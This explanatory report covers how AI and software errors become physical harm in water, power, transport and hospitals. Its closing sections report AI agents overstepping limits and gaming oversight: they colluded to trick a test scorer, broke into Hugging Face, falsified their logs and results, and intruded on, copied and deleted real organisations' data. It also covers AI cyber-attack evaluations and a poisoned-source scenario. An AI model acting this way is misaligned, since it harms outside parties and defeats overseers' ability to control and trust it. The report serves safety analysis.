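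The question was also ambiguous. An agent would answer "No" either if they thought the vehicle was not a school bus or if they recognised the bus but thought its lights were off. Two separate questions would have shown which mistake the agent had made, and the software could have compared each answer with its own camera images.

A wrong "No" is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", which only keeps an empty car waiting for a minute or so, because it can send the car past children who are crossing the road. Waymo could accept a "Yes" immediately but require a second agent to confirm a "No". This would add to the agents' workload, and a second agent looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake, but the extra delay would be worth accepting near a school bus.

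### The recall and the federal query

Waymo had already recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

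Waymo explained the fault on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It had installed a fix on all the cars between 5 and 17 November, so the recall did not take any of them off the road.

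The fix is meant to keep a car stopped when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It helps little if the software accepts an agent's wrong answer that there is no such bus. The January incident therefore exposed a weakness that correcting the August fault could not remove.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

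Human drivers do set a low standard. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars, and School Transportation News reported that the district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a company can change the behaviour of its whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with a city's drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating after clear evidence that its cars are breaking the law, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars. The district's request covered only a few hours of the school day, so Waymo needed better evidence for refusing it than its belief that the fix had worked.

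On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Violations therefore continued, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete and the period afterwards was much longer.

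Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The company says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it, and the period included the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from agents caused some of them, Waymo will have to change how it asks for and uses those answers, as well as how its cars drive.

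## How a software error becomes physical harm

In Austin, an agent wrongly answered "No", which led a car to drive past a school bus that was loading students. The car hit nobody, and most software errors also cause no harm. An error injures someone or cuts off a service only if it affects what a machine or a person does and no check catches it.

At the reservoir, an error can enter at any of the six points in this table.

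| Where the error enters | What goes in | What goes wrong | What the operator sees | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | The water level | The sensor sticks, or the figure is half an hour old | A believable level | A second sensor, and a time stamp beside each reading |
| Model | Past demand and the weather | A new factory uses more water than the training data would suggest | A forecast that is a little low every day | Comparing each forecast with the next day's meter readings |
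| Objective | Electricity prices | The model cuts the power bill by letting the tank run low | A lower bill | A minimum level that the model cannot change |
| Language model's answer | A question about a valve | The model invents a setting | A fluent reply | The written procedure |
| Command | A correct decision to stop the pump | The command arrives late or goes to the wrong pump | "Stop" on the screen | A float switch that cuts power to the motor when the water gets too high |
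| Display or alarm | A true reading of high water | The alarm program has frozen | A quiet screen | A test alarm every minute, and a separate device that reacts if the tests stop |

### False and stale readings

A stale reading can be harder to spot than a stuck sensor because the number keeps changing and was correct when the sensor took it. Suppose the water in the tank rises by a metre an hour while the pump runs, and overflows at 4.3 metres. If a slow connection delivers every reading half an hour late, a controller set to stop the pump at 4 metres will stop it after the tank has been overflowing for 12 minutes.

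AI can make missing data harder to notice. Many models need a complete set of inputs, so engineers often program the software to fill a gap with an estimate or the last known value. The operator sees an ordinary forecast and no sign that a sensor has stopped sending data.

Bad input is a common problem in medical AI. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 safety reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2015 and 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82 per cent of the events, and 16 per cent of the reports described actual harm. Such reports are too incomplete to show how often these devices fail, but they suggest that a hospital should check the data as carefully as the model.

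CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. An operator who hears a pump running while the screen shows it as stopped has evidence that did not come through the software.

### Unfamiliar conditions and drift

Model drift, or loss of accuracy, can be sudden or gradual. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was a sudden change for hospitals using Epic's original sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious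 alerts.

Staff could hardly miss that change. Slow drift towards too few warnings is more dangerous because it gives them less to notice. Suppose a town grows and its water demand forecast falls short by another half a per cent each month. After two years the forecast is 12 per cent too low, but spare water in the reservoir covers the difference. When a heatwave uses up that spare water, the taps run dry within a day.

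Comparing forecasts with meter readings would reveal this kind of drift. A model is harder to check when its warnings change what happens next. If a model predicts that a transformer will fail and a crew replaces it, the transformer never fails, and a correct warning may appear in the records as a false alarm. Engineers would have to inspect the old transformer to find out whether the model was right.

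Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in genuinely new conditions AI may become unpredictable and fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They think infrastructure will always produce surprises, even with better technology. That seems right for a crisis that combines several failures in a new way, though simulated faults can prepare a model for many single failures that its plant has never had.

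### Wrong objectives

A model can also cause harm by doing a badly chosen task well. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found an example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals used commercial software to choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The software predicted costs accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have found the fault.

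A fictional example from CISA and its partners unintentionally shows how a software error could cause physical harm through machinery. In it, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company will judge the project by whether it cuts downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure would usually be worse. The example calls for reliable detection but sets no figure for it, so a model that flagged too few faults could meet the cost target for months before a generator broke down.

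### Fabricated statements

A statement invented by an AI can cause physical harm once a person or another program acts on it. CISA and its partners say that false information from AI in operational technology (OT) could lead to unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage or a halt in production. At the reservoir, an operator might ask a language model how far to open a valve and receive a setting that appears nowhere in the manual. Testing the plant's sensors would not reveal the problem, because the sensors are working correctly.

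Hospitals face this risk when software writes their records. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 per cent of these fabrications were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence to an innocent remark. The recordings were short and some speakers had a language disorder, so the rate may differ for medical consultations. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

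The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based medical transcription tool that erased the original recordings. Suppose the transcript of a consultation includes a drug the patient never took. The doctor might notice when signing the note, but a colleague who reads it a month later has no recording to compare it with. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but it removes the best way to find such an error once the doctor has forgotten the conversation.

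### Wrong and late commands

CISA and its partners note that AI may not respond quickly enough for some operational technology, and that running it in the cloud can add delay. The effect of a delay depends on the equipment. Stopping the reservoir pump ten seconds late raises the water by an extra 3 millimetres, but if a breaker opens ten seconds late after a short circuit, the grid may already be unstable.

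A command can also become wrong if it arrives late. Suppose the model sends a command to stop the pump, but the network delays it for an hour. Meanwhile the level falls, and the operator starts the pump by hand. The old command then arrives and stops the pump. An expiry time on each command would prevent this, because the controller could discard any command more than a minute old.

The operator may not notice a failed command if the screen shows only that the software sent it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a light went out when the control system signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators believed it was shut and did not realise for more than two hours that cooling water was escaping through it. A sensor on the valve would have shown its real position.

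### The blackout of August 2003

Alarm software was a major factor in the largest blackout in North American history, and flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Both cases help in understanding modern AI, although neither involved it, because AI systems rely on the same kinds of sensors and displays and often on people to step in. Investigators also reconstructed both events in unusual detail, which would be harder with a model whose behaviour came from training data.

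On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at about 2.14 p.m. Less than two hours later, power failed across an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

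The alarm software had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn its operators of this failure. The rest of the control system still collected correct readings and sent them to neighbouring companies, but a grid produces far more readings than anyone can watch, so operators rely on alarms to show them where to look.

At 2.41 p.m. the server running the alarm software failed, and a backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff to both failures. They restarted the main server at 3.08 p.m. and their checks showed that every program was running, but the alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming through. An operator first told them about the problem at 3.42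 p.m.

Meanwhile, three major power lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 3.05, 3.32 and 3.41 p.m. None was overloaded, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People outside the control room noticed signs of trouble and telephoned. At 2.32 p.m. a neighbouring utility had reported that the last of these three lines had briefly shut off and come back on. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. The operator showed the same kind of automation bias as the mammogram readers, trusting a silent alarm system as they had trusted an AI that missed a cancer.

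A regional organisation called MISO was supposed to provide a second check. Its program for calculating the state of the grid stopped giving reliable results at about 12.15 p.m. because it was treating a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the data, forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on and went to lunch. A colleague's mistake about a different line then caused further delay. The program was fully working again at 4.04 p.m., two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

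At 4.05 p.m. a protective device on another major line registered heavy load and low voltage as a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line. The device worked as designed. Power surged onto other lines, whose protective devices disconnected them in turn, and by 4.13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down. The task force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started. FirstEnergy's operators therefore had about an hour to act, between the loss of the first line and the start of the cascade, and for most of that time they did not know that anything was wrong.

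NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* attributes the blackout to the decisions behind the alarm processor's failure, rather than to the failure itself. These include running the alarm system without anything to detect a fault in it and restarting the servers without a full test. Another cause it lists is that the company let trees grow too close to its power lines. NERC regards each cause as necessary, so cutting the trees could have prevented the blackout even if the software had still failed.

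NERC also criticises the operators for taking more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm system, when scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time. The criticism is fair, but an absence of alarms is easy to miss, especially for people who are busy answering the telephone. AI that sorts alarms could also leave operators without a warning by wrongly classing an important alarm as routine. A check like the one FirstEnergy's computer staff made would find nothing wrong, because the program would be running normally.

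### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without needing the pilots' approval. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used readings from only one.

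On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the plane's software then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

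The pilots could stop each movement with a switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, so a correct response helped only briefly. The software had no limit on how often it could overrule the pilots because of the same false reading.

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". It based that rating partly on assumptions, which federal guidance allowed, that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the guidance assumed a response within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

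Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the tail directly instead of feeding the software a false reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a possible stall, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews had to work out which of these warnings mattered before they could respond. The simulator pilots had only one problem to deal with, so the test left out most of the time needed for diagnosis.

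One flight supports Boeing's assumptions. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same fault and landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The writer William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine in 2019 that more skilful pilots could have saved both planes that crashed. But the successful crew had a third pilot who was free to think while the others flew, and an airline cannot count on having one. The captain also did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had used the cut-off switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

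The Ethiopian crew apparently did use those switches, according to the NTSB, but the plane was still set to point downwards and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed signs that the power was back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Switching off an automatic system doesn't undo what it has already done, so engineers testing a stop button should also check whether a person can recover from the state the machine is left in.

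The NTSB stressed that its recommendations did not analyse the pilots' actions. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor and the incomplete log. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, puts more of the blame on Boeing's management and the federal regulator. The reliance on one sensor is hard to defend in any of these accounts. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle rises too high, and neither change required AI or faster reactions from pilots.

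### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems are complex enough for small faults to combine in ways nobody expects. Some are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to interrupt them. He thought that systems with both properties would eventually have serious accidents, however careful their staff. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

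A reservoir with hours of spare water is loosely coupled, while a power grid is tightly coupled. AI can make a loosely coupled system more tightly coupled. Suppose a model saves money by keeping the reservoir at 2.1 metres instead of 3. The lower level leaves the operator less time to deal with a broken pump, but it causes no problem until a pump breaks. CISA and its partners list tighter coupling as one way AI could make cascading failures more likely. Sharma and Pursiainen add that failures in electricity and communications often spread to other services, as when the San Francisco power cut stranded Waymo's cars.

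Critics of Perrow point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few accidents. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited their safety to constant training, overlapping checks and letting junior staff stop an operation. If they are right, accidents depend more on management than Perrow thought.

The 2003 blackout partly supports both sides. NERC called its causes preventable, which counts against the idea that such accidents are inevitable. But NERC also found that the industry had repeated mistakes identified after earlier blackouts, including leaving trees untrimmed and training operators poorly. Perrow's theory is difficult to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen. His advice to build in slack is still sound, because spare time and capacity help whether or not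 accidents are inevitable.

Cutting connections can also limit the damage. The blackout stopped spreading partly because regions became cut off from one another, and most of New England kept its power. An organisation that connects its systems to make AI more useful should know which connections it can cut in an emergency and whether each part can run alone.

### One fault in many places

Engineers often protect a system by installing two of something important. If each of two sensors has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause disables several parts at once, such as a flood that reaches both sensors. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both fail is:

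(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

That is about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times as likely as before. The second sensor still helps, but much less than its owner might expect. FirstEnergy's backup server offered almost no protection against the stalled alarm program because it started running the same program in the same stalled state.

Using one supplier's model at many sites creates a similar problem. Suppose each of the 731 hospitals that used Epic's updated sepsis model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year, so that about seven hospitals a year have one on average. If the failures are independent, they are spread over the year and neighbouring hospitals can help. If they all come from a shared fault, the average is the same, but the software fails at all 731 hospitals together in one year out of 100 and at none of them in the other 99. There would not be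 enough staff and spare beds to cover for so many hospitals at once.

Smaller electricity companies may have little choice about sharing AI systems. Stewart and colleagues point out that these companies often buy AI as part of a finished product and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. One cooperative, Dairyland Power, built its own language model system and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. This may be safer than each cooperative using a public chatbot, but a mistake in the shared system could affect them all.

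Shared software also has advantages. A supplier with hundreds of customers sees rare faults sooner than any single customer would, and can fix them everywhere, as Waymo did when it updated its whole fleet in under two weeks. This helps less if a faulty update leaves the machines unable to receive the next one.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The update made the company's software look for 21 pieces of information when only 20 were available. The software runs in the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one by one,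 often by hand.

The fault was an ordinary programming error, not an attack or a bad decision by AI, but it still disrupted physical services. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent appointments, and many family doctors in England could not open patients' records. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because it had trouble matching crews to planes after its computers came back. Most other airlines recovered sooner, so the length of the disruption also depended on how well each organisation restored its own systems.

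Tully and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on US hospitals in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. They used internet scans to check the online services of 2,232 hospitals and found disruptions at 759, or 34 per cent. At least a fifth of the disrupted services were directly involved in patient care. CrowdStrike objected, reasonably, that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected hospitals used its software. Some of the services could have failed for other reasons. The scans also could not show whether any patient came to harm.

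An AI supplier could spread a faulty model as quickly as CrowdStrike spread the update that crashed 8.5 million computers. One precaution is to send each update to a small group first. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of those machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000. This works well when a fault causes an immediate crash. But a new model that misses slightly more strokes than the old one would keep running, and the supplier might send it to every hospital before anyone had seen enough cases to notice.

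### Power, cloud and AI

Pendleton and colleagues describe how electricity, transport and communications increasingly depend on AI, while AI depends on data centres that need electricity, water and communications. A handful of companies run much of the cloud computing involved. A power cut could therefore disable some of the software that engineers would use to restore power.

How serious it would be to lose the software's output depends on how soon people need it next. A grid operator that loses its demand forecast for an hour can use the previous one, because a week-ahead forecast is still useful an hour later. An operator who relies on AI to sort alarms would notice the loss at once in an emergency, when there are the most alarms to sort. Backup generators at data centres don't help if the communication lines to the control room have failed.

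Data centres can also disturb the grid. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief drops in voltage in less than 90 seconds. In response, equipment at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power. According to a 2025 incident review by NERC, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once, which operators had not expected. Voltage rose, and operators had to bring it back down. Switching to backup power was a sensible precaution for each data centre, but it caused a problem for the grid because so many did it together. No AI decision was involved, and many of the centres probably ran ordinary cloud services, but the growth of AI is adding to this kind of load.

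AI is also making electricity demand harder to predict. Stewart and colleagues note that a data centre's electricity use depends on its computing workload, not the weather or the time of day. They worry that people may come to need AI to manage the grid while losing their own understanding of how the grid works. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some workers and leave fewer chances for people to intervene. A control room could test how much it depends on its AI tools by running without them for a day, preferably before a storm makes that necessary.

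### The record of AI incidents

There is very little public evidence of AI itself causing physical disruption at a utility. Much of what official bodies and researchers have published describes what could happen. Pendleton and colleagues' warning that pipes might run dry is hypothetical, and CISA and its partners list risks rather than accidents. Real AI failures cited by RAND, a US research organisation, include agents wiping companies' code and chatbots giving harmful advice, which are serious but very different from physical disruption at a utility.

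There is more evidence from hospitals, but it is hard to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 on a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. After its maker added AI in 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or other problems, compared with eight in the roughly three years before. At least ten of the later reports involved injuries. The company that now owns the product says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused the injuries. The reports are unconfirmed, and their number could have risen because more surgeons were using the system.

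Incidents involving AI are best documented for road vehicles, because federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A utility that reports a power cut does not generally have to state whether AI contributed, and it may not know if it cannot reconstruct what its software did. When AI only advises, a person usually makes the last mistake, so an investigator may record that an operator acted too late and never ask what the AI had forecast.

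The lack of known accidents could therefore mean that AI at utilities is safe, that few utilities let it control anything important, or that nobody has recorded its part in the failures that did occur. Even a complete record would not yet show that it is safe. Suppose 100 utilities had each used active AI for two years without an accident, a total of 200 years of use. A standard statistical rule divides three by that total to give the highest accident rate reasonably consistent with seeing none. The result is 1.5 per cent a year for each utility, or three accidents every two years across all 100.

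## Deliberate interference, and AI agents that go beyond their task

The calculation for those 100 utilities works only if accidents happen by chance, in conditions like those of the previous two years. Someone who wants to cut off a town's water can choose the conditions, so two years without an accident are weak evidence of how a plant would cope with deliberate interference.

### A false picture at the worst moment

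Suppose a fault falsifies a reservoir's level reading on one random day a year, and a false reading is dangerous only on the five days of highest demand. The fault would fall on one of those days about once in 73 years, but an intruder who can falsify the reading can wait for a heatwave, when demand is high.

A second sensor protects less against an intruder than against accidents. Someone who wants a tank to overflow has a reason to make both readings wrong, so multiplying the two sensors' chances of failure doesn't give the chance that both are wrong. It matters more whether the same intruder could alter both. A glass gauge on the side of the tank, read by a person standing next to it, is hard to falsify from a distance.

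Accidents usually leave clues. In 2003 FirstEnergy's alarms were silent, but people who telephoned its control room correctly reported problems. An adversary may try to hide such clues by making the screen show a full tank and no alarms while the tank drains, and watching that screen more carefully would not help the operator.

Operators may not know whether a failure is an ordinary fault or a deliberate act. In Clayton County, Georgia, several water pumping stations failed in the summer of 2026, and residents were told to boil their water. According to WSB-TV's *Water supply under attack by cybercriminals* (2026), the water authority later said that investigators suspected a deliberate act, possibly part of a national campaign. The uncertainty affects the response, because restarting a controller is sensible after an ordinary fault, but after an intrusion, the intruder may still control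 it once it restarts.

### Corrupted data, manipulated inputs and compromised suppliers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks on AI includes corrupted training data, manipulated inputs and compromised suppliers. At the reservoir, corrupted training data might make the model underestimate demand every July, a fault that a test in March would miss. A manipulated input could give an undamaged model a false water level. A compromised supplier could deliver a bad model to every water company it serves, much as CrowdStrike spread its faulty update by mistake.

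Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how tampering with an AI assistant's sources could combine with ordinary human weaknesses. In their scenario, a grid company's AI assistant consults manuals, past incidents and procedures. Someone has tampered with one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator is rushed, tired of alerts and lacks information, and accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure. Other software then reuses the false information, which delays the recovery.

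The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how a common check could fail. An operator who doubts an AI's answer can normally compare it with the written procedure. If the AI and the operator both read the same altered electronic copy, the wrong answer will look correct. A printed copy in the control room would be a better check, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

### Attacks on water and power in 2026

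SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reported that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-connected systems in the US water sector in July, across at least 12 states. CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. However, in a bulletin on 30 July, CISA (2026) described operators locked out of their controllers, boil-water notices, and utilities running equipment by hand for long periods, which residents and staff might well consider significant.

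The July bulletin did not mention AI. On 19 August, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated programs against a common make of industrial controller in sectors including energy and water. The warning described the attackers' scouting and preparation, and listed equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible results. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the targeted device had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. AI therefore probably helped some of the attackers, but nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

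Sabin also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the country's wider supply. Experts told her that AI mainly reduces the time and knowledge an attacker needs to exploit existing weaknesses. They work for companies that sell security products, including Nozomi Networks and Noma Security, so they benefit from customers' alarm. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, takes a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale, but unlikely to change their goals.

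Several groups have tried to measure this ability. Frenos, another security company, asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, including software that monitors water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in 18 to 32 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best American one succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts and the best from elsewhere in 36 per cent.

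Frenos made 2,520 attempts to obtain complete plans, so chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps. But it gave the models information about their targets, and the models only had to write plans, not carry them out. Frenos also did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. On the other hand, its set-up was fairly simple, and better tools might have raised the scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack simulated networks. One of these networks, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had yet completed Cooling Tower. Soon afterwards, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A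 real plant should be harder to attack, because the simulated network was small and had no defenders, and the model started with access to it.

AISI has since made its tests harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the target as a simulated enterprise network, so the result is not direct evidence about pumps or breakers, although an intruder may reach a plant through its business network.

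British officials responded with unusually firm warnings. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. The test results support reassessing those risks, but they can't show when or how often attackers will succeed against real plants.

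### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The companies' staff could not rely on their control systems, so they went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned within hours. The attack did not involve AI, but the recovery shows the value of having equipment that people can operate without the software, and staff who know how to do so.

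Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, urges companies to keep the ability to run without AI. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, but a company could follow this advice without buying anything from Dragos. Keeping that ability could still be expensive. Suppose a water company has 40 pumping stations, and someone has to visit each one every four hours during manual operation. That makes ten visits an hour. If each visit takes half an hour including the drive, five people would have to be working at all times. A company that normally has one operator on duty would need to know where to find the others.

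The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a project to help small operators, suggests a "Day Without Internet" drill. Such a drill would reveal a staff shortage before an attack exposed it.

### Agents that entered real systems

AI agents can also interfere with other organisations' systems without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

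Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Some agents also falsified the record of what they were doing, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false results that an agent had deliberately produced. The examples were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even so, a plant that checked an agent only by reading the agent's own log would have little protection.

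In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. It copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

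Anthropic at first said that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that they tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

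AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar behaviour in its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented people and used them to try to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being vigilant. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Google and Meta models also reached real systems during tests that summer.

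### What the intrusions mean for plant systems

The reported harm in these incidents was to data, accounts and records. None of the reports describes an agent moving physical equipment, although METR's investigation did not cover the full extent of the intrusion at Hugging Face.

The conditions were also very different from those in a water plant. The agents were doing hacking exercises, usually with safeguards switched off, and some tasks could not be completed as intended. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts, used AI to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. A model that only forecasts water demand cannot behave this way, because its output is a number.

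The cases are more relevant to agents that can use other software. EPRI's planning agents, for example, work freely in a simulation of the grid. If a configuration error connected such a simulation to live controls, an advisory system would be able to control the real grid without anyone having decided that it should. The agent's instructions would still describe the grid as simulated, and the engineer supervising it would have no reason to worry about a reckless experiment.

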